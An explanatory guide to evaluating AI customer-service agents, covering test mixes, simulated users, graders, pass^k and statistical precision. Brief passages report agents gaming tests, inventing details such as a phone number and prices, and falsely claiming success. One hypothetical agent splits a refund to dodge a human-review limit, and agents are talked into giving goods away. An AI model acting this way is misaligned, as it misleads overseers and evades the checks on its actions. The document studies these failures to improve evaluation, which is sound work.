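Suppose that 70% of the shop's cases are routine refunds, 20% are exchanges and 10% are disputes, such as a customer who says that a parcel never came although the courier recorded a delivery. The agent succeeds in 95% of routine refunds, 80% of exchanges and 50% of disputes. Its overall score is the average of these three rates, weighted by the share of each kind of case in the tests:

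| Mix of refunds, exchanges and disputes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10, as in real use | 0.70 × 95 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.10 × 50 | 87.5% |
| Equal thirds | (95 + 80 + 50) ÷ 3 | 75.0% |
| 90/8/2 | 0.90 × 95 + 0.08 × 80 + 0.02 × 50 | 92.9% |

Either wrong mix could easily arise. A developer who writes 50 tests of each kind gets equal thirds. Someone who uses only tickets that staff closed within a day might get about 90/8/2, because disputes take longer. The two scores are almost 18 points apart.

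The mix can also determine which of two agents looks better. A second agent succeeds in 90% of routine refunds, 85% of exchanges and 75% of disputes. On the real mix it scores 87.5%, the same as the first agent. It scores 8 points higher than the first agent on equal thirds, but almost 4 points lower on the 90/8/2 mix.

The real mix of cases also changes over time. If exchanges rise to 35% and disputes to 15% in the weeks after Christmas, the first agent's score falls to 83%, even though it handles each kind of case as well as before. The shop should therefore keep the three separate rates, so that it can recalculate the total when the mix changes and see where the failures occur. In 1,000 ordinary cases, the first agent fails in 35 routine refunds, 40 exchanges and 50 disputes, so disputes account for 40% of the failures but only 10% of the cases.

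### Testing extra rare cases and weighting them back

A random sample of 100 tickets would contain only about ten disputes, far too few for a reliable success rate. The usual solution is to test a larger share of rare cases than occurs in real use, then weight the results to correct for this. The shop could run 100 tasks of each kind, which would give a much better estimate for disputes, and weight each task by its kind's share of real use divided by that kind's share of the tests. Routine refunds get a weight of 2.1 (70% divided by a third), exchanges 0.6 and disputes 0.3. The raw score is 75%, and the weighted score is (2.1 × 95 + 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 50) ÷ 3, which is 87.5% again.

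Weighting corrects only the proportions of different kinds of case. If staff chose the 100 most entertaining disputes instead of a random 100, the 50% success rate is wrong for disputes in general, and weighting can't fix this. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of case that was never tested.

The weighted average is the wrong measure for very rare events. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 comes from a thief using a stolen account. A random sample of 300 tickets would probably contain none, so the shop writes 40 such tasks, and the agent pays the thief in ten of them. When weighted by their real frequency, these failures lower the overall score by about a hundredth of a percentage point. But if the shop has 40,000 conversations a year, it can expect about 20 attempts and five successful thefts. It should report this result separately, next to the cost of each theft.

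### Weighting by harm

Another option is to count serious cases for more than their frequency. Qi and colleagues build this into their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework, a proposal for testing whether an agent is trustworthy across the whole range of situations it will meet. They divide trustworthiness into five properties:

- reliability on legitimate requests
- robustness to attacks and bad data
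- safety, mainly respect for permissions
- social and ethical conduct
- operational integrity, such as recovering from faults and staying within budget

Each scenario s yields a measurement m(s) of each property and has a weight w(s). An agent's score for a property is the weighted average:

T = Σ w(s) m(s) ÷ Σ w(s)

T estimates average performance if the weights match how often each scenario occurs in use. Giving severe scenarios extra weight makes T a measure of risk instead. Weighting by frequency assumes that the suite does not already reflect real frequencies. If the shop drew its tickets at random and then also applied the 70/20/10 weights, it would count frequency twice and get 93% instead of 87.5%.

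In their framework, Qi and colleagues also recommend choosing a set of scenarios that covers many kinds of situation, includes the high-risk ones, combines pressures and avoids near-duplicates. They write this as a four-term formula but give no values for the coefficients, and describe it as a design principle rather than a fixed recipe.

They tested parts of the framework in a sandbox with five simulated tools and invented data. In the first trial, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, broke the rules in 4 of 24 scenarios, or 16.7%. Weighted by severity on a scale from 1 to 5, the failure rate was 21%, because some failures were serious, such as sending confidential data outside the company. After the team marked all tool results as untrusted and blocked high-risk actions that lacked approval, one violation remained and the weighted rate fell to 6.2%. The scale still gives severe failures too little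 weight, since the worst counts only five times as much as the most trivial. For the shop, a leaked customer list could easily cost a thousand times as much as a clumsy reply.

The team then ran 13 models through 100 scenarios. Every model scored at least 88% on reliability, but ten of the 13 failed more than half of the 22 safety scenarios. An overall score would therefore depend heavily on the number of safety scenarios, which the team chose by hand. They also deliberately wrote difficult attacks so that the models' scores would differ. The trials show that the five measurements can reveal differences that a single score would hide, but they don't test the framework's central idea of drawing scenarios in proportion to real use and risk. Qi and colleagues leave that for future work with deployment logs and incident reports.

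### From simulated tools to live customers

The shop also has to decide where to run the tests. More realistic settings generally put customers and money at greater risk:

| Setting | Realism | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools that return prepared answers | Low: the agent's actions change nothing | Very low, so the shop can run thousands of trials | None to customers |
| Sandbox, a working copy of the shop's systems | High for tools, lower for customers | Days or weeks to build, then upkeep | Low if the copy is truly cut off |
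| Replayed past cases | High for requests, low for the conversation that follows | Low after removing personal details | Mainly to privacy |
| Supervised pilot with real customers | High | Staff time for every case | Limited by what staff catch |
| Live use | Complete | Low per case, but someone must find out what the right result was | Full |

A less obvious weakness of replay is that the recorded customer answered only the questions that a member of staff asked last March. If the agent asks for a photo instead of an order number, the recording contains no answer. Replay therefore works well for testing the agent's first decision, such as whether a request falls within the policy, but less well for testing a whole conversation.

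The World Economic Forum recommends starting in a sandbox that mirrors the real work, then moving to a controlled deployment under close monitoring, and allowing full deployment only after the agent has proved reliable. In the controlled stage, the organisation checks the agent's choices against human or established decisions. The shop could do this by having the agent draft each refund while a member of staff decides independently. Where they disagree, someone has to look at the case, because the staff member may be wrong. The Forum's playbook also recommends starting with uses where errors do little harm and can be reversed. If the agent sends a $64 refund to the wrong card, for example, the shop can afford the loss.

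A realistic setting does not replace the earlier ones. If a thief with a stolen account appears in one of every 2,000 conversations, a pilot of 1,000 conversations would more likely than not include none. The shop needs the pilot to learn how ordinary customers behave and the sandbox to test how the agent handles a thief.

### Do simulated customers behave like real ones?

In a sandbox, a second language model usually plays the customer, as in the kettle task. Two studies from 2026 replaced that model with people. Both used τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent uses tools, a database and a company policy to serve airline or retail customers. Each task includes written instructions for the customer, so either a person or a model can play the part.

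*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulators were easier to serve than real customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A simulator would often give a full name, email address, order number and date at once, whereas a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When something went wrong, people blamed the agent more often, while simulators tended to politely try another approach.

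Making a simulator more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. The best reached 76, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When they instructed GPT-5-mini to imitate the human habits they had found, some habits came closer, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. Four models that developers had trained specially to imitate people also did badly. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the customer's instructions, so a lower agent score doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

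In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks was 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks in which the agent always failed with a simulated customer to tasks in which it always succeeded, so its average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was 50% by design.

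With American speakers of Standard American English, the average was 50.6%, close to the simulated average, but this hides errors in both directions. Among all the American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance may explain part of the first gap, because each task had only five simulated runs, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better on the sixth. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap.

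The agent also served some customers better than others, which the average does not show. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time, about 11 percentage points below its rate with speakers of Standard American English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A shop that tested the agent with one simulated customer would not find out that some of its customers were getting worse service.

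Failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues traced by hand 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations and 24% of the human ones. The customer alone was at fault in 40% of the simulated conversations and 62% of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too little time on misunderstandings.

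However, the experiments themselves may have caused some of these human errors. The participants in both studies were playing a part, and someone following an instruction sheet is more likely to forget a request than a customer with a broken kettle is. The success rate with real customers could therefore be higher than either study found, though real customers may also be angrier and less patient. Both studies also used English, one agent for the main comparison and a narrow range of tasks.

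Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The smaller set would cover each domain and include easy and hard tasks. The shop could run its 300 tasks with two or three different simulators and ask people from outside the project to play the customer in 40 of them. It could also have the simulator withhold the order number until the agent asks for it. The shop can then check the results with real customers in the supervised pilot.

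### Open-world evaluations

Some jobs depend on outside organisations that a tester can't copy into a sandbox. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe open-world evaluations, which can test agents on such work. These evaluations typically give an agent one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks, in a real setting with live services or users. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and the evaluators mainly study the logs instead of calculating an average. Kapoor and colleagues don't require every feature, so a sandboxed project can still count if it has most of the others.

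One of their examples is similar to the refund agent's work. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent run a small shop in an office, with real stock and real customers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recount how staff at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked the agent into giving everything away. Most simulated customers would not have tried as hard to persuade it.

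The same team has started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, it asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team already knew that agents could write code, so it wanted to see whether one could handle the rest of the process, such as code-signing certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, Apple's forms and a review by Apple's staff.

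The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general harness suited to long tasks. It had a virtual Mac computer and accounts for email, code hosting and Apple's developer services. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The team also did two dry runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $991, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of the usual thirty. Partway through, without being told to, the agent started giving the checks to sub-agents and keeping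 shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The $991 is therefore a poor estimate of what publishing an app has to cost.

People intervened five times. The team attributed four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a crash of the harness. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it had received earlier. It asked for help, then found another stored key that worked. A 45-minute test that stopped at submission would have missed this problem, because it arose while the agent was monitoring the review.

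The agent also made a mistake that the team found only when it studied the logs. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one instead of asking the team. The team had told the agent that it was in a test and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. The team thinks this may have encouraged the agent to invent the number. If so, the test conditions helped to cause the error, and an agent with different instructions might have asked.

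The run succeeded by the team's main criterion, which was whether the app was published. But Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors.

One success is enough to show that something is possible. Four weeks before publishing, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that spammers could use agents to submit apps in large numbers. Such a warning doesn't depend much on whether the agent would succeed every time.

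A business that wanted to rely on the agent would need to know how often it succeeds, and a single run is very weak evidence of that. An agent that completes the task only once in twenty attempts has a 5% chance of passing a one-attempt test. One run is also not enough to rank this agent against others, since the same agent might do better or worse on a second attempt. And because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the run gives no evidence of how the agent would handle a rejection, which is a common part of the job.

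Refunds are short and numerous, so the shop can measure success rates directly and needs this method less. The shop could still use it for the few exchanges that last two weeks and involve a courier and a supplier, by following five of them and reading every step.

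## Judging and counting success

The refund agent's success rates of 95%, 80% and 50% depend on a verdict at the end of every trial. To reach it, the shop needs written criteria for each task and a person or program to apply them. The choice of criteria and the choice of judge can each change the score as much as the choice of test cases.

### Writing success criteria

The shop's description of the agent's intended function is too general to settle whether one conversation went well. Each task needs a required outcome, some forbidden actions and some permitted variation. For the cracked kettle, these might be:

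- required outcome: exactly one refund of $64 reaches the card that paid for order 4417, and the customer knows when to expect it
- forbidden actions: paying before verifying the customer's identity, opening other customers' orders, or misstating the refund policy
- permitted variation: any polite wording, any order of lookups, and an optional request for a photo

Stating which variations are permitted keeps a grader from penalizing harmless differences. Anthropic found that requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, as developers often want to do, is too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody expected. A grader should check the order of steps only when the task depends on it, such as when an agent must verify identity before making a payment.

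Some tasks should require a refusal. If every test customer deserved a refund, an agent that refunded everyone would get full marks. The shop can check whether its criteria are clear by having two experienced staff judge the same ten transcripts separately. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

A good solution can fail even careful criteria. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench (tau2-bench), the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The trial failed under the written criteria, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the user than the expected one.

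Whether this should count as a success depends on whose interests the agent serves, because the airline might have wanted the loophole closed. The shop could face the same question if an agent split a $120 refund into two $60 payments, each below the $100 limit, which would get the customer her money sooner. The shop would probably call this a violation, since the limit exists so that a person looks at large refunds. Whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide whether the solution belongs with the permitted variation or the forbidden actions, add it there, and regrade the earlier trials.

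An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test values followed a pattern, so the agent's code calculated each answer instead of looking it up. The requirements never stated that the database had to keep what users put into it, probably because this seemed too obvious to mention.

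### What code, models and people can judge

| Grader | What it can judge | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Facts in the database or transcript, such as the amount paid | Fails valid results in an unexpected form, and misses anything that nobody wrote a check for |
| Model | Meaning and tone, such as whether an explanation was clear | Passes smooth conversations that contain a wrong action, and can fail good work |
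| Person | Almost anything, including whether the criteria make sense | Gets tired, disagrees with other people, and is slow and expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with models where necessary, and with people mainly to check the other two. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, lists scale and consistency as the advantages of automatic grading, although a consistent grader can still be wrong.

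In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) graded 2,160 customer service conversations from τ²-bench in several ways. When a model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's own code, which compares the final database with the correct one. In one conversation, a customer asked an airline's agent for a cancellation that the policy did not allow. The agent cancelled the reservation anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the model judge passed the agent.

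Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The model judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on the setup, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred.

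The comparison makes the simple rule look better than it is, because the rule relied on an answer key that a live service wouldn't have. The rule would also pass a refund for the wrong amount or to the wrong customer, as long as the task called for some refund. Still, the shop has good reason to check the database with code and use a model only for what code can't judge.

An agent's closing message is also poor evidence of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 9,876 τ²-bench trials. In the parts of the benchmark where only the agent could change the records, the agent claimed success in almost half of the trials it failed. For the same amount of human review, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best model judge did.

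Model judges can also mark a successful attempt as a failure. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives several reasons for this in tests of agents that operate phones. For example, a judge may rely too much on the last screenshot, or miss a change that no screenshot shows, such as a deleted database entry. On five benchmarks, the most accurate of 30 judges gave the correct verdict in 88% to 95% of trials.

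### Checking a model grader against people

The shop can find out how good its model grader is by having people grade some of the same trials. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how thoroughly tests cover an agent's instructions, describes a sensible order of steps. The testers fix the sample size in advance and draw the sample, and two people label it independently. If they often disagree, the criteria are unclear, and a better model won't help. Next, the model grades the same sample. The testers freeze the model's prompt and use it on the remaining trials only when it agrees well enough with the people.

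A model grader can agree with staff on most conversations and still miss the most important errors. Suppose staff find a forbidden action in 10 of 200 conversations. A grader that passed every conversation would agree with them 95% of the time but miss all 10 violations. The shop should therefore calculate both the share of bad trials that the grader fails and the share of good trials that it passes. Ten bad trials are too few to estimate the first share well, so the shop could add 50 conversations with known violations, including some very polite ones.

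If the grader does badly, Anthropic suggests judging each quality, such as empathy or accuracy, in a separate model call with specific criteria. The grader should also be able to answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

### Why a good average must not cancel a violation

When a trial has several graders, the shop has to combine their marks. Suppose it gives 40 points for the right refund and 20 each for verifying identity, sending a confirmation and being polite, with a pass mark of 75. An agent that never verifies identity can then pass every trial with 80 points, even though any stranger could collect a refund from it.

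A safer rule is to fail the trial for any forbidden action, however well the rest went. Partial credit is still useful for the other criteria, because an agent that verifies the customer and finds the order but fails to pay is closer to working than one that fails at the start.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much difference a gate makes. They ran three models on τ-bench and added six checks to the usual test of the outcome. Did the agent's actions follow the policy? Did it describe the policy correctly, report data accurately, and do what it claimed to have done? Did it respect the customer's wishes and answer every question? Each check gives 1 or 0, and the trial's score is the product of the outcome and all six checks, so one 0 makes the whole score 0. These are the results for the retail tasks:

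| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral's model ranked second when only outcomes counted but last when the gate was also applied, partly because it invented details such as prices and confirmation numbers. Across retail and airline tasks, 27% to 78% of each model's apparent successes contained a violation.

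GPT-5 also judged these six checks. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline trials that had succeeded but in which GPT-5 had flagged a violation, and they confirmed the violation in about 94% of them. GPT-5 therefore raised few false alarms in those trials, but the review did not measure how many violations it missed.

A gate can also be too strict. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs treats every violation as equally serious, so a slight misstatement of the policy counts as much as an unauthorised payment. Adding checks gives the grader more chances to fail a faultless trial by mistake. If each check has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly failed, a faultless trial with 30 checks passes only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). The shop should therefore limit the gate to actions it would never accept, and report the number of violations next to the success rate, because correct refunds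 don't make up for one paid to a thief.

### Shadow evaluations

For some work, such as original research, nobody can write complete success criteria in advance. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider the results weak evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted.

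Kirgis and colleagues propose "shadow evaluations". They take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. These graders have spent months on the question, and the agent can't find their answer online.

The team ran two of these evaluations. One task was to find out whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits, and the other was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, with six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional computing credits. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but the agents did all the engineering.

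The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave them up too soon, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that a few failed signals did not justify its claim that no such signal could work. A grader that only checked whether the code ran and the numbers matched would probably have missed this.

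The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it mostly returned "Weak Reject" and listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The human experts were better at judging which faults mattered. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

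In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but their comments were less often factually correct.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. One member of the evaluation team was an author of the second paper, and the team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex showed similar failures, so OpenClaw is probably not the main cause. The results describe agents from mid-2026, and the team plans to test newer models.

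*Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents by having them write follow-ups to published scientific papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers and that a model judge graded each one four times. Only 21 passed the first of three gates, which covered research integrity, and none passed all three. This test covers far more than two papers, but its verdicts depend on a model judge.

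The shop could apply the idea behind shadow evaluations to difficult disputes. A staff member who spent a week settling one last year would be well placed to grade the agent's attempt at the same case.

### Cost, time and effects on users

An agent can reach the right outcome and still not be worth using. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, argue that evaluators neglect the measures that would show this. Of the 84 papers they reviewed from 2023 to 2025, 83% reported technical measures, such as accuracy and speed. Only 30% measured effects on people, such as trust and usability, 30% measured economic effects, and 5% followed a system over time. They conclude that industry's productivity claims are premature.

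The exact percentages are doubtful. In the paper's breakdown, 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers measured effects on people. Both figures can exceed the reported overall rate of 30% only if some papers belong to neither group. Some of the examples of failure are also weak. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues cite a McDonald's drive-through system that added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order, but an ordinary accuracy test could have caught that. They argue more convincingly that a high success rate doesn't account for the work of supervising the agent.

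Suppose the refund agent costs $0.40 in model fees per conversation, and staff time costs $30 an hour. In 1,000 cases, the model fees come to $400. The 125 failures each take staff 12 minutes to put right, which adds $750. If staff also spend two minutes checking every case, that adds another $1,000, for a total of $2,150. Without the agent, staff would need eight minutes per case, or $4,000 in all. The agent therefore saves $1,850, compared with $3,600 if only the model fees are counted.

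Customers' time and effort need their own measures, because the success rate would be the same whether a refund took three messages or twenty. Many real customers would give up before the twentieth. In Cao and colleagues' retail tests, GPT-5 took about two minutes per task and the other models about half a minute. Simulated customers had to write about seven messages to Mistral's agent and five to the others. During a pilot, the shop can also count complaints and customers who write again about the same problem within a week.

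### pass@k and pass^k

Many customers will bring the refund agent much the same problem, so the shop also wants to know how consistently it handles each task. Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task k times. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k trials succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If a task has success rate p and the trials are independent:

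pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For three trials and the shop's usual mix of cases, the calculation looks like this:

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refunds | 70% | 95% | 99.99% | 85.7% |
| Exchanges | 20% | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Disputes | 10% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Weighted average | | 87.5% | 98.6% | 71.5% |

Cubing the average success rate gives 67.0%, which is the chance that three unrelated customers, picked at random, all get the right result. The chance that the agent succeeds three times on the same task is higher, because a first success suggests that the task is fairly easy, so the next trial is more likely to succeed too.

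Even 71.5% may be too low, because it rests on the assumption that all tasks of one kind are equally hard. If the agent always settled half of the disputes and never settled the other half, its pass^3 for disputes would be 50%, not 12.5%. The shop can avoid this assumption by running each task several times and calculating pass^3 task by task. The usual estimate is the share of possible groups of three trials in which all three succeed. For example, if four of five trials succeed, four of the ten possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 40%.

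In Cao and colleagues' results, GPT-5's average success rate on retail tasks was 79%. Raising this to the fourth power gives 39%, but its measured pass^4 was 58%. With the gate for violations, pass^4 fell to 24%. Measuring consistency over many attempts can become expensive, but a statistical method in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five trials per task to closely match the results of 80.

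Which measure is better depends on whether someone can discard the failures. Pass@3 is useful for a programmer who can test three versions of some code and keep the one that works. The shop can't choose among three refunds after sending them, so it should report pass^3.

### How precise is the score?

Suppose the shop draws 200 tickets at random, runs each once and counts 175 successes. The success rate is 87.5%, but another 200 tickets would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error measures this variation:

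√(0.875 × 0.125 ÷ 200) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 4.6 points, so it runs from 82.9% to 92.1%. If the shop repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks, and a margin of one point requires about 4,200 in total.

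The margin is larger for a difference between two scores. If the agent succeeded in 96% of 200 random tasks in March and 91% of another 200 in June, the drop is 5 points with a margin of about 4.8, so it is barely large enough to rule out chance. The shop would usually get a more precise comparison by running both versions on the same tasks, because neither version would get an easier set.

Running 40 tasks five times each also produces 200 results, but they cover only 40 customers' problems. The margin is about 10 points if each task always succeeds or always fails, because the repeats then add no information about other tasks. If all tasks are equally hard, a repeat is as informative as a new task, and the margin is 4.6 points. Most test suites fall between these extremes. The shop should average the five trials of each task, then calculate the margin from the 40 averages.

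Whether repeated trials help also depends on the claim. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. Repeated trials can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely, but the shop needs generalized accuracy to predict how the agent will handle next month's customers. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

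Keller and colleagues also fitted statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and how able each language model is. These often narrow the margin, but they require more assumptions. They also reveal differences in consistency. Language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logic, but their answers to each table question varied less from one attempt to the next. Pass^3 would therefore be higher for the table questions.

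Adding tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models inside them scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1, because each benchmark tested the models in too few harnesses. The shop is comparing complete agents, so it benefits more from extra refund tasks than it would if it were comparing models.

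### When no violation occurs

If 200 independent runs contain no serious violation, the true violation rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of 200 clean runs is (1 − r)²⁰⁰, which is about 5% when r is 1.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, we can't rule out rates up to about 1.5%. In a shop with 40,000 conversations a year, a rate of 1.5% would mean 600 violations.

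Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit on the violation rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even that rate would allow 40 violations a year. The same calculation applies to tests of a single danger. Even if the agent refused the thief in all 40 stolen-account tasks, its failure rate on such tasks could still be about 7%.

The calculation assumes that the grader catches every violation. If it catches only half, 200 apparently clean runs are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. Im's weaker judge caught at most one forbidden change in 11, and at that detection rate that upper limit would be about 16%.

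## Finding where the agent works and where it fails

To decide which conversations to watch, the shop's staff need to know what the failures have in common, which an average success rate of 87.5% does not show. The shop can find out by changing one condition of the tests at a time.

### From a lower score to a boundary

Suppose the shop takes 60 routine refund tasks and makes four altered copies of each. Every copy changes one thing and leaves the customer, the product and the correct refund as they were:

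| Changed condition | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline: English, one parcel, no faults) | 57 |
| Hurried wording with typos | 54 |
| Customer writes in Spanish | 51 |
| Payment tool times out once | 56 |
| Order arrives in two parcels | 30 |

All the rows use the same 60 tasks, so an easier set of tasks can't explain the differences between them. The differences could still be due to chance, because the agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose seven tasks switched from success to failure in the Spanish copies and one switched the other way. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the shop should run more Spanish tasks before drawing a conclusion. It should also repeat any surprising result on fresh tasks, because checking ten conditions that have no effect at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one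 false alarm.

The drop for two parcels is too large to be chance, so the next step is to read the 30 failed transcripts. Suppose they show that the order tool lists each parcel separately and that the agent usually reads only the first list. The agent succeeded in 28 of 30 tasks when the broken item was in the first parcel, but in only 2 of 30 when it was in the second. In most of those 28 failures, it told the customer that they had never ordered the item.

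Staff therefore need to take over only when the item came in the second parcel, not for every order sent in two parcels. Given the cause, a likely fix is to make the tool return a single list.

Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. Eight conditions make 28 pairs, too many for most organizations to test properly, but past incidents show which conditions tend to occur together.

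### Four measures of reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants check whether a system behaves the same way each time, how it copes with unusual conditions and how bad its failures are, not just its average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures them with twelve metrics. The paper covers ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks.

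**Consistency** is the degree to which an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. If pₜ is the agent's success rate over several runs of task t, and there are T tasks, outcome consistency is:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

If the refund agent reaches its 50% success rate on disputes by always settling the same half and never settling the others, every pₜ is 1 or 0, and C is 1. If it instead has a 50% chance of settling each dispute, every pₜ is 0.5, and C is 0. The shop would much prefer the first agent, because it could learn which disputes to send to staff. In practice, five runs per task would give the second agent an average C of about 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

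Unlike pass^k, this measure gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. Other metrics compare the types of action in each run, their order and their cost.

**Robustness** is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

R = min(accuracy under the change ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

R is 51 ÷ 57, or 0.89, for customers who write in Spanish and 0.53 for orders in two parcels. A ratio makes agents of different ability easier to compare, but it does not show how many customers are affected. A fall from 95% to 85.5% and a fall from 50% to 45% both give 0.9, although the first adds almost twice as many failures.

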